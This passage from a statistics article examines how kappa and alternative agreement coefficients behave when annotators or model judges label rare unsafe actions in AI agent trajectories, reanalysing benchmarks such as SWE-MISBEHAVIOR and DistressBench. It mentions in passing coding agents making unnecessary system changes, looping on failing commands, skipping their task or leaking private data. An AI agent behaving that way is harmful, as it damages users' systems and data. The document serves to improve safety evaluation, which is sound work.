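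False alarms also make the relative difference between agents look smaller. If one agent acts unsafely in 1% of runs and another in 2%, these annotators would report 2.9% and 3.8%, so a doubling would look like an increase of about 30%. At true rates of 25% and 50%, they would report 24% and 46%, which nearly preserves the doubling. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, study a similar dilution in epidemiology, where errors in classifying people weaken the measured association between an exposure and a disease. They relate kappa to the amount of dilution and conclude that, under certain circumstances, kappa provides some information about the validity of a result as well as the repeatability of the labels.

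They also caution that measurement quality may vary and that two annotators' errors may not be independent. Both cautions apply to agent trajectories. A long log with an ambiguous instruction is likely to mislead two annotators at once, and two model judges may share a bias. Suppose that at the 1% base rate, half of each annotator's false alarms fall on trajectories that the other also wrongly flags. Kappa would then be 0.61 instead of 0.27, although neither annotator is more accurate. The fixed-quality model shows how the base rate affects kappa when nothing else changes, but it should not be used to infer real annotators' accuracy from their kappa.

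### Different thresholds put a ceiling on kappa

Annotators can also agree on which conduct is worse and differ only on how bad it must be to count as unsafe. Suppose one annotator flags 60 of 1,000 trajectories and the other flags 20. Their agreement is highest when all 20 are among the 60. Then *a* is 20, *b* is 40, *c* is 0 and *d* is 940, so Po is 0.96, Pe is 0.9224, and the highest kappa possible with these flag rates is 0.0376 / 0.0776 = 0.48.

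In general, if the stricter annotator flags a share p₁ and the more lenient one a smaller share p₂,

maximum kappa = 2p₂(1 − p₁) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

When both annotators flag only a small share of actions, the highest kappa their flagging rates allow is roughly 2 / (1 + *r*), where *r* is how many times as often the stricter annotator flags actions as the other does. This maximum is about 0.67 if the stricter annotator flags twice as often, 0.5 if three times as often, and 0.18 if ten times as often.

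So a kappa of 0.48 can arise in different ways. In the rare table, both annotators flag 20 trajectories, so kappa could have reached 1, but each passes half of what the other flags. Here, the strict annotator flags everything the lenient one does, and kappa is as high as the flag rates permit. The first pair needs to discuss what the rule means, while the second may only need a clearer threshold, for example on whether drafting a forbidden email counts or only sending it. Kappa alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but *b* and *c* can, since they are 10 and 10 in the rare table and 40 and 0 here.

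Dividing kappa by its maximum would give the second pair a perfect score of 1. That score fairly describes how consistent their judgments are with each other, but it is misleading about the labels, because the measured unsafe rate would be 6% or 2% depending on which of them did the labeling.

### Sparse violations by coding agents

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, is a good test of how far rarity explains a low kappa. Three annotators independently labelled 200 agent trajectories for four kinds of violation, and their majority vote became the human label. Three model judges then labelled the same trajectories. The published figures measure each judge's agreement with the human majority, but not the annotators' agreement with each other.

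A file-reading violation means the agent failed to read files it needed or read files it didn't need. An instruction violation means the agent did not do the task. Environment violations are unnecessary changes to the system the agent runs on, such as installing packages. Resource violations include endless loops and repeating a command that keeps failing. Each cell below gives percent agreement and then Cohen's kappa.

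| Judge | File reading | Instructions | Environment | Resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Every kappa in the last two columns lies between −0.02 and 0.01. The benchmark's developers attribute this largely to Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox. Both violations are rare, so Pe is close to 1, and the developers argue that a few disagreements on positive cases then "mechanically deflate" kappa despite high raw agreement.

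Cell counts would settle the matter, but none are given. With 200 runs, though, each percentage corresponds to an exact number of disagreements, and very few sets of whole numbers also reproduce the kappas. If both sets of figures come from the same 200 labels, the human majority found one environment violation, and no judge flagged that run. Gemini flagged 14 other runs, Claude 3 and DeepSeek 51. For resources, the majority found three violations. Gemini flagged 10 runs and Claude 1, but neither flagged any of those three. DeepSeek flagged 105 runs, including two of the three.

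The rarity explanation is partly right, because one or three cases are far too few to show how well a judge detects violations. Claude flagged three runs but missed the single environment violation. If it had flagged that violation too, its kappa would have been 0.40 instead of −0.01. But the kappas are near zero because Gemini and Claude caught none of the violations that the human majority found, not because of a quirk in the statistic despite good agreement on those violations. DeepSeek's raw agreement on resources was not even high, since it matched the humans on only 48% of runs.

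The developers also read the judges' reasoning and found that most of the disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs, where they suspect the judges lost track of cumulative resource use. This seems plausible, but if it is right, the judges made mistakes, and an agreement statistic should reflect them.

Rarity is a much less plausible explanation for low kappa on the file-reading labels. In the benchmark's main results, this violation appears in 18.5% to 98.5% of runs, depending on the combination of agent, model and task type. The three judges were also compared against the same human labels, so the human base rate was the same for all of them, yet Gemini's kappa was 0.85 and Claude's was 0.08.

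The same reconstruction shows that the humans gave the rarer label to 29 of the 200 runs. (Kappa stays the same if the two labels are swapped, so we can't tell from the figures whether the rarer label was violation or no violation.) Gemini matched the human label on 23 or 24 of those 29 runs, Claude on 2 and DeepSeek on none. A script that always gave the more common label would have agreed with the humans on 85.5% of all runs, slightly more than the 85.0% for Claude and DeepSeek. The developers describe the models' agreement with humans on file reading as strong, but this is true only of Gemini.

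The low kappa on the instruction labels can also be explained without the paradox, because raw agreement was not high. Claude disagreed with the human majority on 63 of 200 runs, and its kappa of −0.12 means it agreed with the majority somewhat less often than expected by chance, given its flag rate.

This matters for the benchmark's results because the developers chose Gemini as the main judge, partly for its high average percent agreement. For one agent, Gemini reported environment violations in 53% of the runs that involved executing or testing code. The reconstructed sample doesn't support such flags, since the human majority rejected all 14 that Gemini raised there. Many of the reported violations may well be real, though, because an agent told to run code has more opportunity to change the system.

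### When the labels hardly vary

If both annotators label all 1,000 trajectories safe, kappa is undefined. They agree perfectly, but because neither flagged anything, we can't tell whether they would flag the same trajectories as unsafe.

Kappa is undefined when neither annotator flags any trajectory as unsafe. If one annotator flags a single trajectory and the other flags none, kappa is 0. If the other annotator flags that trajectory too, kappa is 1. With 1,000 or more trajectories, percent agreement is at least 99.9% in all three cases. A team should therefore report an undefined kappa as undefined, with the counts beside it, and not replace it with 0 or 1.

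Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, encountered both undefined and nearly undefined values of kappa. They collected 6,675 prompts from eight published sets of malicious requests and had five model judges sort them into requests for working software ("CODE") and requests for information ("KNOWLEDGE"). These labels apply to prompts rather than agent actions, but the statistical problem is the same. Fleiss' kappa was 0.767 across the prompts that all five judges labelled.

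Young and Moody then compared the panel's majority labels with those of an earlier panel that shared no judges with it. On two of the sets, with 320 and 473 prompts, both panels chose CODE for every prompt. Young and Moody report 100% agreement and leave kappa undefined.

Within the new panel, four sets were almost entirely CODE. Kappa was slightly negative on all of them, while the average share of agreeing judge pairs stayed high:

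| Prompt set | Prompts | Majority label CODE | Agreeing pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalwareBench | 320 | 320 | 98.9% | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 473 | 473 | 97.5% | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 1,993 | 92.5% | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 160 | 160 | 85.0% | −0.081 |

Young and Moody call kappa uninformative on these sets and treat the share of agreeing pairs as the appropriate summary. The RedCode figures show what would be lost. All five judges said CODE on 100 of its prompts, and on the other 60 exactly one judge said KNOWLEDGE. That makes 60 KNOWLEDGE votes out of 800. If the judges had cast them at random at that rate, about 9 pairs of votes would have landed on the same prompt. None did. So no judge's doubt about a prompt was ever shared by another, and the negative kappa records that. (If one judge cast all 60 votes, no pair could have coincided, and a kappa with separate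 marginals for each judge would be exactly 0.)

Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. Young and Moody want to know which prompts ask for code. At least four in five judges labeled each RedCode prompt CODE, which is good evidence that the prompts do ask for code, and the few KNOWLEDGE votes are of little interest. In most agent evaluations, however, people want to count the rare label. Young and Moody suggest that when one label covers more than 95% of a set, researchers should report percent agreement beside kappa or in its place. Reporting both is sensible, but percent agreement alone would be 98% for the no-overlap table, even though its annotators never agreed that a trajectory was unsafe.

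The same thing can happen when failure is the common label. In *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026), three model judges decided whether a deliberately weak model had failed on prompts designed to break it. Each judge labeled 90% to 97% of the responses as failures. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of prompts, but their kappas ranged from −0.05 to −0.11. The percentages are consistent with 30 prompts, the size of the pilot, but not with the 45 that the study reports. With 30 prompts, one judge passed one response and the other two passed three each, and the published kappas imply that no two judges passed the same response.

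Khandelwal thinks the judges agreed mostly because failures were common, not because they read the hard cases the same way. That seems right, although seven passing votes are limited evidence. Khandelwal also reports disagreement by type of task, which is more useful here than the overall kappa. The judges never split on reasoning prompts but split on a third of the instruction-following prompts.

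### Whether kappa is at fault

Critics of kappa regard its low values for rare labels as a defect. Gwet cites Feinstein and Cicchetti for situations in which kappa is "unduly low" even though the raters agree almost perfectly. On this view, two annotators who match on 98% of trajectories have done well, and their kappa is only 0.49 because it corrects for chance in the wrong way.

The critics disagree about what should replace kappa. According to Shankar and Bangdiwala, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on the positive label and agreement on the negative label separately. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* makes a similar case for medical diagnoses, because the separate figures tell a clinician more than a single coefficient does. For a rare label, positive agreement is close to kappa. In the rare table, positive agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.49. Positive agreement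 is easier to explain, because 0.50 means that the other annotator agreed with half of all flags.

Other critics prefer coefficients that stay high when one label dominates, such as Gwet's AC1. Shankar and Bangdiwala compared several of these on constructed tables and across different base rates with the annotators' accuracy held fixed. With accurate annotators, every coefficient still changed with the base rate, but AC1 and Bangdiwala's own B-statistic changed less than kappa. In a table where the annotators agreed on only one of the two labels, kappa was negative while AC1 and B stayed close to percent agreement. They count this in favour of AC1 and B, which assumes that percent agreement was the right answer. If the annotators never agree on the unsafe label, kappa's negative value is more useful.

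Kappa's defenders consider the low value correct. They include Kraemer and co-authors, whom Moons and Vandervieren quote against Gwet. Vach took a similar view in a 2005 paper titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*.

The fixed-quality example supports kappa's defenders on whether the labels can be trusted, which matters most for an evaluation. The annotators are equally skilled at every base rate, but their labels are less reliable when unsafe actions are rare. At a base rate of 50%, they report an unsafe rate of 46%. At 1%, they report 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Most of the trajectories they flag at that base rate are safe, so the kappa of 0.27 is a reasonable warning.

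Kappa is a poor measure of annotators, as its critics argue, because it depends on the trajectories as well as on the people who read them. A kappa of 0.4 on rare violations may reflect more careful work than 0.7 on common ones. For the same reason, fixed verbal grades for kappa are doubtful, including the Landis and Koch scale, which Young and Moody use to call 0.767 "substantial".

The distinction will matter whenever agents improve. Suppose a developer keeps the same annotators and guidelines as in the fixed-quality example while successive versions of an agent bring the unsafe rate down from 10% to 1%. Kappa would fall from 0.72 to 0.27 even though the annotators were as careful as before, so it would be a mistake to retrain them for carelessness. But about two thirds of their unsafe flags would now be false alarms, so the developer would also be wrong to dismiss the fall as a paradox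 and keep publishing an unsafe rate based on those flags.

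## Statistics proposed in place of kappa for rare labels

Statisticians who think kappa is too low on rare labels have proposed two kinds of replacement. One keeps the form (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) but uses a smaller Pe. The other gives up on a single coefficient and reports agreement on each label separately. These are the values on the three constructed tables of 1,000 trajectories, with kappa for comparison:

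| Statistic | Two-label formula | Balanced | Rare | No-overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's kappa | Pe from each annotator's own rates | 0.96 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| PABAK | 2Po − 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | Pe = 2p(1 − p) | 0.960 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Positive agreement | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Negative agreement | 2d / (2d + b + c) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

PABAK and AC1 stay at 0.96 or above even when the annotators never flag the same trajectory.

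### PABAK

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes the two indices behind it. The prevalence index, PI = (a − d) / N, shows how far the agreed cases lean towards one label. The bias index, BI = (b − c) / N, is the difference between the annotators' flag rates. Some algebra on Cohen's formula gives

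kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²), where PABAK = 2Po − 1.

PABAK is the value kappa would take if the prevalence index (PI) and the bias index (BI) were both zero. In the rare-label table, PI is −0.96 and BI is 0, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.9216) / (1 − 0.9216) = 0.49. Setting PI to zero gives a PABAK of 0.96.

Setting the indices to zero amounts to replacing *a* and *d* with their average, and *b* and *c* with theirs. The average of *a* and *d* is 490 in both the rare table (10 and 970) and the no-overlap table (0 and 980), so the adjustment turns both into the balanced table. It therefore credits the annotators in the no-overlap table with 490 shared flags when they had none. Nobody knows how well these annotators would agree if half the trajectories were unsafe, and their lack of shared flags so far gives no reason to expect good agreement.

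The same formula has several other names, including Bennett's S, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient and Holley and Guilford's G. All of them assume that chance labelling picks every label equally often. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the version for *q* labels, in which Pe is 1/q and the coefficient is

(q × Po − 1) / (q − 1).

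This version depends on how many labels the form offers, including unused ones. At 80% agreement, it gives 0.60 for two labels, 0.70 for three and 0.78 for fourteen. If a team added a third label, such as "run failed", and never used it, its coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 with no change in the answers.

For two labels, PABAK gives the same information as percent agreement. It is more useful when reported with the two indices, because a reader can then rebuild the whole table. For example, the share of trajectories that both annotators flag is (Po + PI) / 2, which is 0.01 in the rare table. Byrt and his co-authors wanted researchers to report the indices alongside kappa, but *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that researchers often leave out such extra figures.

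### Gwet's case for AC1

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, follows from his objection that kappa's chance-agreement term, Pe, treats every label as a possible guess. His opening example has two raters label 125 people "+" or "−". They agreed on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers counterintuitive. But the raters never gave "−" to the same person, though one used it twice and the other five times.

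The model behind AC1 assumes that an annotator either knows an item's correct label and gives it, or guesses. A match counts as chance agreement if at least one of the two annotators guessed. Pe is the share of items on which at least one annotator guesses, multiplied by the probability that the labels match on those items.

Gwet sets the probability of a match at one half, because a guess between two labels is roughly a coin toss. Nobody can observe the share of items with a guess, so he approximates it from how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the unsafe rate over both annotators' labels, the variance of a single label is p(1 − p). Its maximum is 1/4, when the labels split evenly, and Gwet takes the ratio of the two, 4p(1 − p), as the share of items with a guess. If a trait is known to be very rare or very common, an even split of labels suggests a lot of guessing and a lopsided split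 suggests little. Half of 4p(1 − p) gives

Pe = 2p(1 − p).

In the rare table, p is 0.02, so under the model 7.84% of trajectories involve a guess, and half of those produce a match by chance. Pe is therefore 0.0392, and AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.979. With K labels, Pe is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by K − 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a 2017 paper on the kappa paradox, points out that this Pe cannot exceed 0.5, even if some annotators label completely at random.

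Gwet gives three further arguments for AC1. The first, in *Inter-Rater Reliability* (Gwet, 2002), is that if annotators are equally good at recognising both labels, and good at it, their reliability should be high when the trait is very rare or very common. In his example, two annotators each label 90% of the positive cases and 90% of the negative cases correctly, and they agree on 82% of items at any base rate. As the base rate falls from 50% to 10% and then 1%, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.39 to 0.07, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.74 to 0.78.

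Gwet also thinks that when two pairs of annotators agree equally often, the pair with more similar flag rates should score higher. Kappa can rank them the other way, which is its second paradox. In his example, both pairs agree on 60 of 100 subjects. The annotators in the first pair label 60 and 70 subjects positive, and those in the second label 60 and 30. Kappa is 0.13 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, while AC1 is 0.27 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

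The last argument is a simulation in which Gwet generated labels from his own model, with the trait present in 95% of subjects, and compared each coefficient with the true reliability that the model implies. When both annotators guessed on 5% of subjects, kappa averaged 32% to 39% below the true value and AC1 less than 1% below. When one annotator guessed on 20%, kappa was 56% to 60% too low and AC1 about 1% to 2% too low. AC1 also varied much less from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 100 subjects, against 0.16 for kappa. Menzner and Leidner cite later simulations by Konstantinidis and co-authors, who also found that AC1 often varied less and recommended it for small samples with skewed labels.

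### What AC1 measures

The simulation shows that AC1 is a good estimate of what Gwet calls the true reliability, at least when one label dominates. But in his model, that true value depends only on percent agreement. Whenever someone guesses, the two labels match half the time and differ half the time, so there are exactly as many lucky matches as disagreements. The true Pe is therefore 1 − Po, and the true reliability is

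(Po − (1 − Po)) / (1 − (1 − Po)) = (2Po − 1) / Po.

When two annotators agree on 98% of items, this statistic is 0.980 regardless of how the items are distributed across the four cells of the agreement table. Even if estimated without error, it would have the same value at that level of agreement whether the annotators shared half their flags or none.

The no-overlap table also fits the model naturally. Suppose no trajectory is unsafe, and each annotator is unsure about 20 of the 1,000 and decides those by coin toss, flagging about 10. The two sets of flags almost never overlap, and every flag is a mistake. Reliability is still 0.98 because both annotators are certain and correct about roughly 960 trajectories. That value reasonably describes the labels as a whole, but it doesn't help someone who wants to count or study the flagged trajectories.

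The same difficulty arises with Gwet's 90%-accurate annotators. At a base rate of 50%, 90% of each annotator's flags are correct and AC1 is 0.64. At a base rate of 1%, each would flag 108 of 1,000 trajectories, 9 correctly and 99 wrongly. Only about 8% of the flags are then correct, yet AC1 rises to 0.78. Gwet's complaint about kappa is fair if the goal is to measure how often a randomly chosen label is correct, since that stays at 90% at both base rates, but most people who label agent trajectories want to know about the unsafe ones.

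AC1 depends on the table only through Po and the pooled rate p, so it also is not higher just because two annotators have similar flag rates. Gwet's pair with similar rates scored higher because its pooled rate, 65%, was further from 50% than the other pair's 45%. In an invented example where two pairs again agree on 60 of 100 items, AC1 is 0.20 for a pair whose annotators each flag 50 items and 0.31 for a pair whose annotators flag 90 and 50.

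The assumption about guessing is doubtful for agent trajectories as well. An annotator who is unsure about a rare violation probably leans towards "safe" rather than choosing at random. The model also does not allow for confident mistakes. If one annotator is sure that drafting a forbidden email breaks the rule and the other is sure that it does not, the model still has to attribute their disagreement to guessing.

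If two annotators each flag a random 2% of trajectories without reading them, they agree on about 96% of the trajectories, with a kappa of 0, a PABAK of 0.92 and an AC1 of 0.96. Menzner and Leidner warn that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive for independent labels like these. They also cite a reply by Vach and Gerke (2023), who stress that AC1 is not a drop-in replacement for kappa because switching to it changes the underlying model rather than correcting the estimate of the same quantity.

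The formulas support Vach and Gerke. Scott's Pe, p² + (1 − p)², is how often two independent annotators with the pooled unsafe rate would agree, while AC1's Pe, 2p(1 − p), is how often they would disagree. On the rare table, the two are 0.9608 and 0.0392, which add up to 1. Pi is therefore 0 when the annotators agree as often as independent labelling would predict, whereas AC1 is 0 when they agree as often as independent labelling would predict they disagree. That zero point is hard to justify outside Gwet's guessing model.

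Since AC1's Pe for two labels always lies between 0 and 0.5, AC1 always lies between PABAK and percent agreement. At 98% agreement, AC1 can only be between 0.96 and 0.98, while kappa can be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.96. This narrow range probably accounts for much of AC1's steadiness in small samples, because AC1 changes little whether or not the few rare flags coincide. A published AC1 of 0.90 therefore implies percent agreement of 90% to 95%, but gives no further information about agreement on the rare label.

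For the same reason, the verbal scales for kappa should not be used to interpret AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a 2025 review, warns that values of the two coefficients are not comparable and that the Landis and Koch wording is inappropriate for AC1. That scale calls anything above 0.8 "almost perfect", so it would apply that label to the agreement between the annotators who never opened the trajectories.

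When annotators tick several kinds of violation, a combined AC1 makes poor agreement on rare kinds even harder to see. Menzner and Leidner show that it is a weighted average of the separate AC1s in which a kind with base rate p has weight p² + (1 − p)², so rare kinds count for more. In the earlier invented example, kappa was 0.9 for a common kind and 0.2 for a rare one. The corresponding AC1s are 0.91 and 0.97, and the badly labelled rare kind raises the combined AC1 to 0.95.

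Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* recommends over kappa, has the same weakness. It is a² + d² divided by the sum of the product of the two annotators' unsafe totals and the product of their safe totals. In the rare table, a² is 100 and d² is 940,900, so shared flags have almost no effect on B. B is 0.960, 0.979 and 0.980 on the three tables, the same as AC1 to three decimals.

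### Positive and negative agreement

Cicchetti and Feinstein's two statistics, positive and negative agreement, together distinguish all three tables. Negative agreement alone cannot distinguish the rare table from the no-overlap table because it is 0.99 for both.

Positive agreement is the harmonic mean of a / (a + b) and a / (a + c), the shares of each annotator's flags that the other annotator also flagged. When one annotator is much stricter, the two shares are more useful than their mean. If the strict annotator flags 60 trajectories and the lenient one flags 20 of those 60, the shares are one third and 1, and positive agreement is 0.50. The rare table also has a positive agreement of 0.50, but both of its shares are one half.

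Positive agreement can be calculated for more than two annotators by counting pairs of labels. In the invented study of 500 trajectories, three annotators gave 36 flags in total. Comparing each flag with the other two annotators' labels for the same trajectory gives 72 comparisons. The other label was also a flag in 44 of them, so positive agreement is 0.61. Fleiss' kappa was 0.60.

Positive agreement has no correction for chance. This hardly matters for a rare label, where kappa is almost the same number, but it matters a great deal for a common one. In the misleading-context scenarios of *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, one model judge called 78% of runs unsafe. Two annotators who each flagged trajectories at random at that rate would reach a positive agreement of about 0.78. Comparisons of positive agreement across benchmark scenarios with very different unsafe rates should therefore include each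 scenario's rate.

In *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, Silveira and Siqueira (2022) computed ten coefficients for every possible two-by-two table with 1 to 68 items, 1,028,789 tables in all. They ranked G, which is PABAK, first and AC1 a close second. They placed positive agreement, which they call Dice's F1, among the worst, objecting that it ignores *d* and so uses only part of the table.

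Their ranking makes sense if agreement on either label matters equally, as when two tests sort patients into two groups of similar interest. It is less relevant if the rare label matters more than the common one. Tables of at most 68 items also contain very few rare cases, since a label that applies to 2% of items would appear about once in 68.

Counting *d* also lets anyone raise PABAK or AC1 by padding the sample with easy runs. Suppose a team adds 1,000 harmless trajectories to the rare table and both annotators correctly call all of them safe. PABAK rises from 0.96 to 0.98 and AC1 from 0.979 to 0.990, even though nothing has changed about how the annotators handle unsafe actions. Positive agreement stays at 0.50, and kappa goes from 0.490 to 0.495.

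Joint negatives deserve credit in some tasks. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, where most boxes should stay empty and confirming that a defect is absent is part of the job. They suggest asking whether the annotators considered each label and whether confirming its absence is worth as much as confirming its presence. An annotator who checks every tool call in a trajectory against a list of prohibited actions is doing the same kind of work as the engineers, but *d* counts their negatives the same way as those of an annotator who skims a long log and sees nothing alarming.

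### Kappa and AC1 in DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) reports both coefficients for labels with very different base rates. The benchmark tests how chat models reply to people in a suicidal or self-harm crisis, so its labels apply to replies in conversations, not to agent actions. Three licensed clinicians independently judged whether replies met written criteria, such as offering the right crisis line, and together they covered 2,908 reply-criterion pairs.

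The table lists the seven groups of criteria in order of AC1. Percent agreement and both coefficients are the published figures for the clinicians. The last column, agreement on the rarer verdict, is calculated from the others as p + kappa × (1 − p), where p is the share of the rarer verdict.

| Criteria about | Share met | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the rarer verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
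| Disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Avoiding moralization | 90% | 85.9% | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Crisis resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Avoiding harmful content | 85% | 84.4% | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Compassion | 75% | 79.7% | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| De-escalation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Identifying the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal for de-escalation, where the base rate is close to one half and both versions of Pe are therefore close to 0.5. They differ most for disclaimers and moralization. Rein and colleagues attribute the gap to the prevalence paradox and call AC1 "the more faithful summary" where a base rate is extreme. They argue that a reader who saw only the kappas would wrongly conclude that disclaimers and moralization are too ill-defined to evaluate, although the clinicians agree most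 on these two groups.

The labels don't support that reading very well. Even by percent agreement, moralization comes third, behind crisis resources. When one clinician judged that a reply met a disclaimer criterion, another agreed only 31% of the time, and when one judged that a reply had moralized, another agreed 28% of the time. These are the two lowest figures in the column, for the two groups with the highest AC1. They are higher than the 5% and 10% that blind labelling would produce, so the clinicians had some shared idea of what they were looking for, but only a weak one.

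AC1 accurately summarizes percent agreement, which the benchmark's table already lists in the next column. Elsewhere in the paper, Rein and colleagues say that human agreement was weakest on the disclaimers dimension, which is much more accurate than their comment on the table.

The difference affects what the benchmark can claim. The median model met 8.3% of disclaimer criteria and the best one met 84.6%. The high percent agreement is good evidence that most replies lack the disclaimers, and a gap of 76 points is too large to blame on a few disputed verdicts. A comparison between a model at 5% and a model at 10% would be on much weaker ground, because it would rest entirely on the "met" verdicts that the clinicians seldom shared. (A panel of three model judges produced the scores. It agreed with the clinicians on disclaimers better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.55.)

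AC1 is more helpful on identifying the distress, where it is the lowest of the seven, although percent agreement is also lowest there, at 75.1%. Rein and colleagues traced this disagreement to the guidelines. A criterion might require that the reply "identifies that this could be a suicide attempt". The guidelines did not specify whether the reply had to name the danger or could just act on it, so clinicians could grade the same reply differently.

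### When a missed unsafe action is the costly error

Suppose one annotator reviews each trajectory before an agent goes into service, and an unsafe action nobody flags could do real damage. The rare table records a trial in which two annotators reviewed the same 1,000 trajectories.

PABAK and AC1 both indicate that a second annotator would change about one label in fifty. That rate helps in planning how much work adjudication will take, but it doesn't show how many of the changed labels would be for unsafe actions that the first annotator missed.

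Negative agreement is closer to the question, but easy to misread. Of the 980 trajectories that the first annotator passed, the second also passed 970, or 99%. The second annotator flagged the other 10, and both annotators flagged a further 10. Because safe labels are so common, disagreement on only 1% of them accounts for half of the second annotator's flags.

Positive agreement is 0.50, so when one annotator flags a trajectory, there is an even chance that the other would not. Kappa, at 0.49, is a reasonable substitute. A team that cannot tolerate misses would probably do better to send a trajectory to a third reviewer whenever either annotator flags it. The third reviewer would then read 30 trajectories instead of the 20 that a single annotator would flag, which is little extra work for 10 more candidates. If *b* and *c* are very different, the team should also look at the share of each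 annotator's flags that the other also made, since one lenient annotator may account for most of the missed flags.

None of these statistics shows which disputed flags are correct, or how many unsafe actions both annotators missed, since those misses are counted in *d*. PABAK and AC1 treat the shared misses as agreement. For example, suppose both annotators flag 11 actions, each alone flags another 10, and both pass 969. If both had missed one of the 11 shared flags, positive agreement would fall from 0.52 to 0.50 and kappa from 0.51 to 0.49, while PABAK would stay the same and AC1 would rise very slightly.

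## Weighted kappa for ordered severity grades

On a severity scale, some disagreements are much worse than others. For example, a scale might use 0 for no harm, 1 for a slip the user can easily undo, 2 for lasting damage to the user's own files, and 3 for private data sent to a stranger. Two annotators who grade a trajectory 0 and 1 probably disagree about whether a small lapse is worth recording. If their grades are 0 and 3, at least one has missed or misread the most important event in the log.

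Cohen's kappa penalizes all disagreements equally, because it depends only on whether two labels match. Weighted kappa, the usual remedy, lets researchers set a separate penalty for each pair of grades, and the result can depend heavily on the penalties they choose.

### Two tables with the same kappa

In these two invented tables, two annotators grade 200 trajectories from 0 to 3. They agree on 180 and disagree on 20.

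| Grades given | Near-miss table | Far-apart table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Both 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Both 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Both 3 | 8 | 8 |
| One 0, the other 1 | 20 (10 each way) | 0 |
| One 0, the other 3 | 0 | 20 (10 each way) |

Both tables have 90% percent agreement and a kappa of 0.76. To three decimals, kappa is slightly higher for the far-apart table (0.759 against 0.756) because its additional 3s spread the labels out, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. Yet the annotators in the near-miss table agree on every leak to a stranger, while those in the far-apart table each report 18 leaks and agree on only 8.

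### How the weights enter

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, generalised the coefficient by giving each pair of grades a weight for how serious the disagreement is. The formula has the same form as Krippendorff's alpha:

weighted kappa = 1 − Do / De.

D_o is the average disagreement weight across all trajectories. It is the sum, over every cell of the table, of the share of trajectories in that cell multiplied by the cell's weight. D_e is the same sum with the shares expected by chance, which are the products of the two annotators' own rates of using each grade. Matching grades have weight 0. If every other weight is 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

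Two sets of weights are standard. Linear weights equal the difference between the two grades, |i − j|, and quadratic weights equal its square, (i − j)². Confusing 0 with 3 counts three times as much as confusing 0 with 1 under linear weights, and nine times as much under quadratic weights. Doubling every weight doubles both Do and De, so kappa depends only on the ratios between weights.

In the near-miss table, the annotators differ by one grade on 20 of 200 trajectories, so the observed disagreement Do is 0.1 with either linear or quadratic weights. Each annotator uses the four grades 150, 30, 12 and 8 times, which gives an expected disagreement De of 0.632 with linear weights and 1.196 with quadratic weights. Linear kappa is 1 − 0.1 / 0.632 = 0.84, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.1 / 1.196 = 0.92.

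In the far-apart table, the same 20 trajectories each have a linear weight of 3 and a quadratic weight of 9, so Do is 0.3 with linear weights and 0.9 with quadratic weights. Each annotator now uses the four grades 150, 20, 12 and 18 times, which gives a De of 0.794 with linear weights and 1.820 with quadratic weights. Linear kappa is therefore 0.62 and quadratic kappa is 0.51.

The trajectory counts show the reason for the gap. The near-miss table has 20 confusions between grades 0 and 1, where chance would produce 45, and no disagreements between other grades, where chance would produce about 37. The far-apart table has 20 confusions between grades 0 and 3, where chance would produce 27. Its annotators hardly beat chance on the confusion that matters most, and heavier weights make that failure count for more in the result.

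Some papers and software define the weights as credit for partial agreement instead of as penalties for disagreement. On a four-grade scale, quadratic credit is 1 for a match, 8/9 for neighbouring grades, 5/9 for grades two apart and 0 for grades three apart. Both conventions give the same coefficient, provided that the weights entered follow the convention the program uses.

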